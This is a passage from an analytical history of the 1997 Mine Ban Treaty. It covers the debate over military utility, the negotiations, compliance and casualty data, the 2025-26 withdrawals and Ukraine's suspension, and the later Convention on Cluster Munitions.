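The ICRC hired Patrick Blagden to answer the generals. He had been an engineer in the British Army for 34 years and then the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance. In *Anti-personnel Landmines*, a talk he gave in Vilnius, Blagden (2004) called it "quite a conversion" to go from teaching how useful mines were to advising people not to use them.

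The ICRC had no access to classified material, so Blagden worked from published sources and officers' recollections. He found that armies rarely followed their own rules on mines. He also considered 26 conflicts and found none in which mines had played a major part in the outcome.

In one of his examples, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in Kuwait before the Gulf War. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two hours. In another, infiltrators in Rhodesia used shovels to dig a path through a 25-metre-wide border minefield in about two hours. The army widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but people still got across. In a third, South African engineers talked their commanders out of laying a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia in 1988, partly because an enemy could have gone round it in half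 an hour.

Blagden conceded that mines could slow an attack and slightly increase the attacker's losses. He thought they had fully succeeded only in frightening and containing civilians.

Officers from eight countries discussed the study in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed its conclusion that the "appalling humanitarian consequences" of mines far outweighed their limited military use. By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed it.

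One group of military experts unanimously defended the mine in 1994, and another unanimously condemned it two years later, probably because different kinds of experts took part. The 1994 experts repeated the doctrine of their national forces, while those of 1996 spoke for themselves, at the invitation of an organisation that had already called for a ban. Many of the later signatories had retired and no longer answered to a defence ministry. Blagden's history was also open to challenge. In a letter that the ICRC printed in the study, Australia's defence minister said that his country's troops in Vietnam had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and had cleared them before leaving.

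Better support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which was working for the Pentagon and had no reason to help the campaign. In 1994 it concluded that anti-personnel mines had much more limited uses than anti-tank mines. It added that they would be too valuable to consider for arms control only under a demanding set of assumptions about future wars.

None of this settled the question. Almost two years after Canada had banned mines, Friesen (1999), in a study for the country's defence department, was still asking whether they had a significant effect on a modern battlefield. But the campaign did not have to settle it. The EU consortium's text, drawing on the political scientist Richard Price, says the burden of proof shifted. Governments that wanted to keep mines now had to show that they were indispensable, when before they had only had to say that they were useful. They had little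 evidence, because no army seems to have studied the matter systematically. By then the most senior American officers were telling the Senate that they would accept a ban once they had an alternative, or once the main producers banned theirs. This was a much weaker case for mines than the experts had made in 1994.

### Inside the negotiations

Campaigners and ICRC lawyers commented on Austria's drafts from the Vienna meeting onwards. Readers can use Maslen and Herby's account to check which of the changes these groups sought were adopted.

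| Request | Who pressed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "primarily" from the definition of a mine | ICRC and ICBL | Adopted |
| Keep a ten-year clearance deadline, and let states apply for more time | ICRC | Adopted, for all mined areas |
| Help survivors return to work and social life | ICBL | Adopted |
| Investigate reports of mine use through an independent body | ICRC | Partly adopted, as fact-finding missions |
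| Spell out how states must enforce the ban at home | ICRC | Mostly not adopted |
| State expressly that the treaty binds rebel forces | ICBL, with Colombia | Not adopted |

Both organisations thus did more than lobby, since the change to the definition closed the largest loophole in the CCW's rules, but they were not co-authors of the treaty. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), a paper on the lessons for campaigners, quotes the political scientist Max Cameron as saying that the treaty met the original objectives of groups like Mines Action Canada "point by point". That is about right for the ban itself but too generous for the rest. Cameron also notes that campaigners had to wait in the hallways during some expert meetings, which annoyed them because they thought they knew the subject better than many delegates did.

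### Pressure at home

Canada is the best-documented case of a government changing its position. In 1995 its defence department opposed a ban. The UN had mistakenly listed Canada among the countries that had stopped exporting mines, and André Ouellet, Axworthy's predecessor as foreign minister, urged the defence minister, David Collenette, to make the listing accurate by halting exports. Collenette's officials told him to refuse because they saw a halt as a first step towards further restrictions. He eventually agreed to it but made no other concessions.

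Ouellet then said publicly that he personally thought mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, an official in his department, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, whose supporters flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy. In January 1996 the government announced a moratorium on using, producing and transferring mines. When the ICRC's study came out two months later, the foreign ministry promoted it as a military point of view, helped by the endorsement of two retired Canadian officers. Collins sees little sign that anyone inside the defence department persuaded it that a ban was needed. The department seems to have still opposed a ban when it lost the argument in cabinet.

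Kamnerdrat credits Handicap International with stirring up enough anger about civilian injuries to make France drop the Conference on Disarmament and back the Ottawa Process. This account is a little too simple, since France was still supporting both at the end of the Oslo conference. He says public pressure also moved Britain away from the American position, but gives no details. Both countries had elected new governments in May and June 1997, shortly before they came to support the treaty, so it is hard to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the elections.

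### Survivors, Diana and the Nobel Prize

People who had lost limbs to mines spoke for the campaign and helped organise it. One of them, Tun Channareth of Cambodia, was among those who accepted the Nobel Prize on the ICBL's behalf. The EU consortium's text credits survivors with putting the process on a "human plane" that traditional arms control lacked. That is plausible, because delegates had to discuss technical definitions in front of people whom mines had injured. But it is an impression, and nobody has shown that survivors changed a particular government's vote.

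Diana, Princess of Wales, brought the campaign its largest audience. In January 1997 she walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola, followed by cameras. Maslen and Herby list the press attention after her death among the reasons for the success at Oslo, but they name no government that changed its position because of it. Nearly all the states that could vote at Oslo had qualified to do so before she died. The attention may still have made it more embarrassing to weaken the treaty text.

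The Nobel Prize is the only event whose effect campaigners quantify. Most of them had hoped only that the 89 states that adopted the treaty would sign it, according to Human Rights Watch, which credits the prize with raising the number of signatories to 122.

If we count from the 97 states behind the Brussels Declaration, there are 25 extra signatures to explain, not 33. Eight weeks passed between the prize announcement and the signing, not "less than one month" as the account has it, and every undecided government faced the same deadline during those weeks. Testimony from governments that decided in October or November would help show whether the prize mattered, but the account doesn't name any. The prize may have brought in a handful of states, or perhaps a couple of dozen.

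### How a norm spreads

Political scientists quickly began studying the mine ban because it looked like a case of states changing their behaviour over an idea of what was right. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes how norms develop in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people who care about an issue, persuade some governments to act on it. Once enough governments have joined, others follow in a cascade because they want to conform, look legitimate or think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

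Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In their main example, women's suffrage, twenty states had adopted it by 1930, more than eighty years after the first campaigns, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for mines at May 1997, when 60 states supported a ban. It also matters which states join. Support from Britain and France mattered more than most because they had produced mines, and South Africa's did because of its moral standing under Nelson Mandela.

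The growth in support fits Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norm tipping reasonably well. Just over 40 states supported a ban in May 1996, 60 a year later, and 97 by the end of June 1997. But the last increase came at the Brussels conference, where governments had to sign a declaration if they wanted a vote at Oslo. A government that joined in June may have been imitating its neighbours, or it may have wanted a say in the text. The theory offers no way to distinguish these motives, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has yet explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

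Their more useful test for whether a norm exists is whether governments feel they have to explain themselves. When the United States gave reasons for keeping mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a rule against them, since governments don't bother to justify weapons that others consider normal. The test doesn't show whether the rule changes what armies do.

### Who elected the campaigners?

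Several Canadian scholars objected to the influence of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver asked, "Who elected the NGOs?" David Lenarcic worried that Canada's government had become beholden to special interest groups that answered to nobody. Collins sets out these objections at some length, although he sympathises with the campaign.

Events at Oslo give them some support. Valerie Warmington, the chair of Mines Action Canada, was also a member of Canada's official delegation. When Canada began looking for a compromise with Washington, she told the group's Ottawa office, something a diplomat would expect to lose her job for doing. The office then put out a press release accusing the government of "selling out" the treaty.

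Cameron replies that a government held hostage should show signs of constraint, and that the most important decision, Axworthy's deadline, surprised the campaigners. He thinks the partnership was democratic because it forced officials to defend their policy in public, not because campaigners took part in the negotiations. Canada also explored the compromise despite the campaigners' objections. The campaigners could not bind governments, which had to sign and then ratify the treaty.

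This is a better answer to the charge that campaigners had undue power than to the question of whom they spoke for. Many countries had weak national campaigns or none at all, and such groups had little influence under military governments. Canada's official review named the partnership with campaigners as a key to the treaty's success, but it relied heavily on a survey completed by 201 of the about 2,400 people at the signing events. Fewer than 40 respondents were from Africa, the most heavily mined continent.

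### Was the mine an easy target?

Collins also discusses Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby, who criticised the campaign from the opposite position. They thought states signed because they already recognised that mines had doubtful value, and so gave up little by signing. They also thought that the ICRC, by debating military usefulness and suggesting alternatives, had accepted the armies' terms of debate and left other ways of killing people unquestioned.

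Collins thinks this is too harsh, and points to the laws of war that the ICRC has helped build. The record also casts doubt on the charge that mines were an easy target. Defence ministries fought hard to keep them, and armies gave little sign in 1994 that they thought mines worthless.

But the critics and the ICRC agreed on the central fact that anti-personnel mines did little for the armies that used them. The campaign got governments to accept this, which it could not have done if the evidence had pointed the other way. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists a high level of uncertainty about policy among the conditions for such campaigns to succeed, along with a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Uncertainty about mines was unusually high because armies had relied on them for half a century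 without checking whether they worked. Douglas Roche, a Canadian campaigner against nuclear weapons, said in 1998 that landmines were "almost a peripheral security concern" for major governments, whereas nuclear weapons were central.

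## What the treaty says and what it has achieved without the major military powers

### What counts as a mine

The Mine Ban Treaty closed a loophole in the CCW by dropping the word "primarily" from the definition, so it covers any mine designed for a person to set off, even if the mine also has another purpose. In return, governments exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices. A mine meant for a truck therefore stays legal even if it kills a soldier who tries to lift it. Maslen and Herby trace the exemption to a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made about the CCW protocol.

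Some anti-handling devices go off at the lightest touch. Following a British proposal, delegates at Oslo widened the definition of these devices to cover those that activate when somebody tries to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. Several governments held that a mine that explodes when a passer-by brushes against it is therefore an illegal anti-personnel mine. The treaty doesn't state this explicitly, so a lot depends on how each army interprets "intentionally".

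The definition also covers homemade devices that work like anti-personnel mines, an interpretation that Australia persuaded the conference to accept. Canada's implementing act covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. The treaty does not cover a charge that a soldier fires by remote control, because the victim does not trigger it, but it does cover the same charge on a tripwire. Armies can therefore still legally use some explosives to stop infantry.

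### A ban without exceptions

Article 1 of the treaty commits each state party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines. Austria's first draft had a separate article applying the treaty in both war and peace, but governments dropped it because "never under any circumstances" already covered both. At Oslo, several states tried and failed to allow reservations during armed conflict or to delete the rule against reservations altogether.

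This made the treaty less flexible. A government that could accept the ban everywhere except on one border had to accept the whole treaty or stay out. A consensus forum would probably have granted that government its exception, and granted other governments theirs.

Governments still found some limited flexibility in how they interpreted the treaty. It forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, which was awkward for NATO members whose troops serve beside Americans. When Canada ratified, it declared its understanding that merely taking part in a United Nations operation with a country that uses mines is not assistance. Governments also disagreed over whether the ban on transfer stops the United States from moving its own mines across an ally's territory.

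States may also keep some mines for training deminers, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Italy wanted a more specific limit, and several governments said when the treaty was adopted that one or two thousand would be enough. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual survey of how states behave, counts 62 members that retain mines. Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000, and another 21 states kept more than 1,000 each.

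### Deadlines that bend and a deadline that doesn't

The treaty gives a state four years to destroy its stockpile, with no extensions, and ten years to clear its mined land, with extensions of up to ten years at a time. The more flexible deadline for clearance makes sense because a government often has no idea how many mines are in its fields, whereas it knows roughly what is in its depots and can destroy it once it has the money.

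At the Brussels conference in June 1997, the United Kingdom asked for an exemption from clearance for land of little economic value and little danger to civilians. It had in mind the Falkland Islands, where it faced plastic mines that detectors could not find. The ICRC wanted a fixed date for everyone, because a duty to clear land "as soon as possible" would remove any urgency. It also proposed the eventual compromise, which was that states needing longer would have to apply to the other members, who could then judge the applicants' progress and see what help they needed.

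Members still use that procedure heavily. Twelve states presented requests in December 2025, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the record of that year's meeting of states parties. Angola got until the end of 2030, on the understanding that it would report every April and submit an updated work plan by April 2028. Argentina got until 2029 on the grounds that it cannot clear the Falklands, which it claims but doesn't control. Britain says the islands have no mines left.

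Extensions to mine-clearance deadlines have become normal. Of the 32 states with current deadlines, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more, and members missed their goal of finishing everywhere by 2025. But a rigid deadline would have kept Angola and Cambodia out of the treaty or put them in breach, and the treaty would have been of little use without the most heavily mined countries.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect, and it took effect on 1 March 1999, less than fifteen months after the signing. Belgium had suggested letting early members apply the main prohibitions before that date, and Mauritius and Switzerland had done so by April 1998. The Marshall Islands was the last signatory to ratify, in March 2025.

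### Trust, reports and the Landmine Monitor

Governments disagreed over verification in 1997 partly because they disagreed about what sort of treaty they were writing. Older humanitarian treaties, such as the 1925 ban on poison gas, prohibited a weapon without setting up a way to check compliance, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland argued in Brussels that a humanitarian treaty did not need detailed verification, and that requiring it might even discourage states from joining. Uruguay wanted effective checks so that the treaty would be more than an expression of good intentions.

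Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, made perhaps the most useful point when it argued that cooperation would produce more information than trying to "catch" violators. Central American governments were eager to report their mines because they wanted foreign help in removing them. This was a good argument about poor countries with mined farmland, but it didn't apply to a government that wanted to hide a stockpile. Inspectors would also have struggled to find a hidden stockpile, since mines are small and an army can store them in any barracks.

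The final text leaned towards cooperation, with no standing inspectorate or routine inspections. Under Article 7, each state must report on its stocks, its mined areas and the mines it retains, first within 180 days and then every year. Under Article 8, a state that suspects another of a violation can send it questions through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can take up the matter and, by majority vote, send up to nine experts for up to 14 days.

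Campaigners filled part of the gap in 1998, when the ICBL set up the Landmine Monitor, which collects official reports, news, interviews and, increasingly, soldiers' posts on social media. The Monitor has no right to enter depots or compel answers, but it can publish without any government's permission, and it covers states that never joined the treaty.

Compliance was good for a long time. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) describes only a small number of known or alleged violations since 1999. Greece missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile in March 2008, Ukraine missed its own in June 2010, and both still have mines. Members also noted in December 2025 that the reporting rate "remains low", which weakens a system that depends mainly on reports.

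A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia has since tested Article 8. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, where Thai soldiers had been injured, and Cambodia denied it. The treaty's compliance committee and the UN Secretary-General both took up the matter. In November 2026, the Monitor still attributed the mines there to unconfirmed actors, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The question had then been open for sixteen months, a long time given that both states are members and take part in the meetings. The procedure seems to work best when the accused state wants to clear its name and the accuser is willing to believe it.

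### Mines destroyed, cleared and sold

Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stockpiles, which together held more than 55 million mines. That is about two-thirds of the 84 million mines that the US State Department estimated were in the ground worldwide in the mid-1990s. Without the treaty, armies might have scrapped some old stock, but they are unlikely to have destroyed this many mines or worked to a four-year deadline.

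Clearance is much slower. Members destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines in the ground in 2024, and the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the 2025 totals at 115,000 mines destroyed and 163 square kilometres cleared. UN deminers were removing about 85,000 mines a year in 1994. The treaty therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of mines available to lay, and clearance alone would have made slow progress against the millions laid each year in the 1990s.

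Members reported releasing a much larger area in 2024, over 1,100 square kilometres. Surveyors released about 80 per cent of it without clearance, by collecting information that ruled out mines. This is still useful because farmers can plough a field once they know it is safe.

Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026, and that the number of contaminated states fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. However, the 57 includes a few territories that are not states, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives a figure of at least 65 when it adds places where contamination is only suspected. New mines have also offset some of this progress. Burkina Faso, whose ratification brought the treaty into force, first reported that it had no mined areas, but has since found new ones and asked for more time.

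Production has also shrunk. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The 2025 Landmine Monitor lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty: Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not ruled out future production.

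Open trade in mines had almost disappeared, although the United States had stopped its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, a state party. Iran has also advertised mines for export.

### What the casualty figures count

The Monitor recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, ten per cent more than in 2024. About 84 per cent were civilians. The table gives the totals for selected years, mostly as first published, though later editions of the Monitor often revise them.

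| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 25 a day, or roughly 9,000 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2016 | 8,605 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by almost two-thirds in the treaty's first fourteen years, then rose sharply with the wars in Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan, and have never returned to their 2013 low. The Monitor counts only recorded cases, so its totals can't be compared with the claim of 2,000 victims a month that campaigners used in the 1990s, which was an estimate of everyone hurt.

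The totals also include casualties from devices other than factory-made anti-personnel mines. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), they cover mines of every type, leftover cluster munitions and other unexploded ordnance. In 2024, manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties and improvised mines caused 2,077. Anti-vehicle mines, old shells and other devices, some of them unidentified, caused the remaining 2,662, over 40 per cent of the total.

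Old shells, however, account for only part of the recent rise in casualties. Casualties from manufactured anti-personnel mines, which the treaty was written to abolish, tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached their highest level since 2011.

Casualties are difficult to count in the worst-affected countries. The preliminary figures for 2025, released in June 2026, listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, but the final count in November was 1,891. The same preliminary data listed only 275 in Ukraine, although more than a fifth of the country may be contaminated, and that figure probably leaves out most soldiers.

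Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, together accounted for half of all recorded casualties in 2025. Both would probably have high casualties even if they had joined, so their share is not proof that membership protects people. Myanmar is in a civil war, and Syria's total rose by more than 50 per cent because refugees were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell.

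The treaty does little to stop armed groups from using mines. It requires governments to punish people on their territory who use them, but this has little effect where the government has lost control. The 2025 Monitor found armed groups using mines in ten member states, nine of them in West or Central Africa. Destroying state stockpiles has left these groups fewer factory-made mines to steal or buy, but they can build their own.

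### Conduct outside the treaty

The main theoretical case for a treaty of this kind is in political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which also began without the strongest states. Bower argues that a treaty with many members changes what governments in general expect of one another, and that this affects powerful states because they rely on the same body of law and diplomacy for their own purposes. They adjust their behavior, or explain why they haven't, while still denying that the treaty binds them.

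For about 25 years, the United States was the best example of restraint by a country outside the treaty. Clinton called early for a ban, refused to sign in 1997, and then set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. Obama limited mines to the defence of Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that through all these reversals the country made no new mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the world's largest funder of mine clearance.

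It is hard to say how much of this was due to stigma. The export ban came before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces patrolled roads and villages and controlled the air. Scattering mines would have endangered mainly their own soldiers and the people they were supposed to protect, so they gave up little by not doing it. Still, every administration felt it needed a published policy on mines, though they are a fairly minor weapon and governments don't usually publish such policies on mortars, for example. Most of the policies described mines as something to be limited.

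The American position has changed. In 2024 Biden made a "limited exception" to his policy and sent mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the policy. His memo allows American forces to use mines anywhere in the world and lets combatant commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans even though they stop working after a time.

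Russia shows little sign of the effect that Bower describes. It has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukraine's foreign ministry says the use began in 2014. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines. The army's use has grown, and almost two-thirds of townships have some contamination. Iran and North Korea have mined their borders. China is harder to judge. The Monitor doesn't list it among recent users or active producers, but China has fought no large war since 1997 and so has had little occasion to use mines.

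Fourteen states outside the treaty, including India, Israel, South Korea and Myanmar, sent observers to its meeting in December 2025, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

The treaty's own effect is hard to isolate. Comparing members with non-members would overstate it, because the governments with the least use for mines were the readiest to join. Comparing casualties before and after 1999 would also overstate it, because the end of wars in Angola and Sri Lanka reduced casualties too. The best evidence is what particular governments did after joining, such as Finland's destruction of its large stockpile. The treaty clearly changed the conduct of states that joined. Its effect on states that did not join was probably real but weak, and it was weakest on governments fighting for territory.

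### Five members leave

Governments argued at length in 1997 about whether a state should be able to leave the treaty. Austria's first draft allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events had put a state's supreme interests at risk. Some governments wanted to prohibit withdrawal because states would be most likely to leave during a war, when the ban mattered most. Mexico proposed a compromise based on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the final text follows it. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is then in an armed conflict, in which case it takes effect when the conflict ends.

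No state used the withdrawal clause for a quarter of a century. In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and the last, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

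All five border Russia, which is not bound by the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale against another neighbour. They have small armies, long frontiers, or both, and would need to hold back an attacker until allies arrived. The war in Ukraine has also weakened one of the campaign's best arguments, Blagden's finding that mines had not played a major part in the outcome of any war he studied. Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive.

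The withdrawal clause may have led these states to leave sooner. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban in a crisis, so a state that waits until it is under attack cannot leave. A government that thinks it might one day want mines therefore has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Critics of the withdrawals replied that the mines would lie on the withdrawing countries' own land and harm their own people. Türk (2025), in *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw*, pointed to the loss of farmland and free movement for decades after a war. At the Geneva meeting, some delegations accepted the five states' security concerns, while others denied that any military use could justify the damage. The members recorded their "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained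 that this wording was too mild.

Critics are right to question whether the withdrawals are necessary. Russia's minefields mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and the treaty leaves anti-tank mines and remote-controlled charges legal. To justify leaving, a government would have to show that its defence needs anti-personnel mines in particular, and the five withdrawing governments have mostly argued from the general threat. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. But in the countries closest to Russia, the burden of proof has shifted back since the 1990s to supporters of the ban, who now have to explain why a threatened country should do without mines.

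The five promised to keep observing the laws of war and supporting mine clearance. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines again, so the list of producers may soon include former members for the first time.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not use the treaty's withdrawal clause because it was already at war. Instead, it told the United Nations in July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty as of 17 July. According to fundsforNGOs (2025), it relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state end or suspend a treaty after an unforeseen and fundamental change in the circumstances on which its consent was based.

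The legal case for Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty is weak. The treaty's drafters foresaw war, so they wrote "never under any circumstances" and barred withdrawal during a conflict. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected to the suspension, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Kyiv. The December meeting affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, after negotiations that Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes as challenging. All five withdrawing states attended the meeting, but Ukraine did not.

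PAX's *Joint statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty*, from a group of civil society organisations, warns that the precedent could weaken any humanitarian treaty in wartime. That seems right, because a rule about how to fight does little if a state can set it aside when fighting starts. The result is still uncomfortable, since five countries at peace left lawfully because they feared an invasion, while Ukraine had no lawful way out after it had been invaded.

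The ruling has had little visible effect on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch told the members in June 2026 that several sources indicated that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines since 2024, on an unclear scale, and that people in Ukraine were manufacturing them. The Monitor's 2026 edition lists Ukraine among the users. In 2023 Ukraine promised to investigate allegations dating from 2022, but it has reported nothing since. It has also stopped filing its annual report, so other members don't know how many mines it has left. They still count Ukraine as a state party with all its obligations, but they have no inspectors and are reluctant to punish a country under attack.

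Membership has fallen only from 166 to 162. The treaty reached 166 members in late 2025, after the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, and since then five have left and Lebanon has joined. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praises Lebanon for joining during a conflict on its own territory. Lebanon's decision shows that a government at war can still want the ban, but it does little to reassure governments that fear a Russian invasion.

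## The method repeated for cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Governments have since used Canada's method for two other weapons. Norway led the process that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Several of the same states led the process that produced the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which used a similar voting rule, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

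### How Norway left the CCW

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode when they land and then pose much the same danger as landmines. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the UN estimated that up to 40 per cent of Israel's submunitions had failed to explode.

The CCW had dealt with only part of this problem. In 2003 its members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of every kind after a war, but the protocol did not limit cluster munitions themselves. At a review conference in November 2006, a few months after the fighting in Lebanon, some members proposed negotiating a protocol on them. Several others objected, which was enough to block the proposal under the consensus rule. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own process. Human Rights Watch's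 *An Agenda for Action* (2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is a work of advocacy that urges governments to use the method again for autonomous weapons, so its judgements should be read with more caution than its dates.

Norway invited governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that came agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Norway worked with a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Austria, Ireland and Mexico had also been in the core group for the mine ban. Over the next year, governments met in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and the core group revised its draft after each conference.

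UN negotiators often put every rival version of disputed wording in square brackets, then spend weeks trying to remove the brackets. The core group instead circulated texts without brackets, so a government that disliked a clause had to persuade others to change it and could not simply keep its own version in the text.

Governments could take full part in the final conference, in Dublin, only if they endorsed a declaration agreed at Wellington, which committed them to negotiating from the core group's draft. As in 1997, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but nobody called one. On 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting, the 107 participating states adopted the treaty by acclamation. They included 7 of the 14 countries that had used cluster munitions and 17 of the 34 that had produced them.

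The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil opposed the treaty. American officials said the CCW was the proper place for the subject because all the major military powers belonged to it. They had made a similar argument for the Conference on Disarmament in 1997.

### A definition and a clause for allies

The Oslo declaration promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording left room to argue that some caused acceptable harm, and governments that had bought newer models wanted to keep them.

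The final text bans cluster munitions but excludes any weapon that meets all five of its conditions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to find and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it misses, and deactivate itself electronically if that fails. Australia interprets this exclusion as allowing it to keep a German-designed artillery shell that releases two self-guided submunitions.

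The exclusion resembles the one the United States sought in 1997 for its self-destructing mines, but it is much narrower. A munition does not qualify just because it has a self-destruct mechanism or because its manufacturer claims that few of its submunitions fail. Most of the tests concern design features that an outsider can check. An older munition with dozens or hundreds of small submunitions cannot pass them, whatever its failure rate.

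Negotiators also had to decide what would happen when a member's troops fought beside Americans. The United States lobbied from outside the conference, and Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom raised the same concern inside it. The resulting clause, Article 21, lets members take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. But members may not use the weapon themselves, and they must try to discourage others from using it. When Canada ratified the mine ban, it dealt with this problem by declaring its own understanding of that treaty.

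Campaigners had reason to dislike the clause. British ministers, for example, approved a policy that let the United States keep its cluster munitions on British territory. But the clause also let an American ally give up its own stock while remaining an ally. Before Dublin, diplomats thought the treaty's success could depend on the United Kingdom. Shortly before the conference ended, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would withdraw all its cluster munitions from service, despite American lobbying and objections from some British officials.

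In December 2008, 94 states, including 18 of NATO's 26 members, signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo. The treaty needed 30 ratifications, ten fewer than the Mine Ban Treaty, and entered into force on 1 August 2010.

### What members destroyed and others kept using

The treaty gives members eight years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their land. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, reports that 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Only six members still keep live ones for research and training, and Germany, which has the most, keeps 50. Some members of the mine ban have each kept more than 12,000 mines.

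There are no reports of a member using cluster munitions since 2008. Someone used them in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a member, but the survey could not establish who. Only about half the members regularly file their yearly reports, so confidence in their conduct depends a good deal on campaigners and journalists.

Clearance is slower, as it is with mines. Eleven members have finished, none of them in 2025. Donors and affected members spent about $116 million that year on addressing cluster munitions in member countries, including $33 million that Germany spent on its own land. The United States froze its foreign aid in February 2025, which disrupted clearance in Southeast Asia, and later cancelled grants for Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

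States outside the treaty regularly use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals the survey has recorded, and 927 of them were in Ukraine. Leftover submunitions caused 117 of these casualties. Attacks caused the other 946, which clearance could not have prevented. Campaigners against mines, by contrast, could say that most victims were hurt after the fighting had ended.

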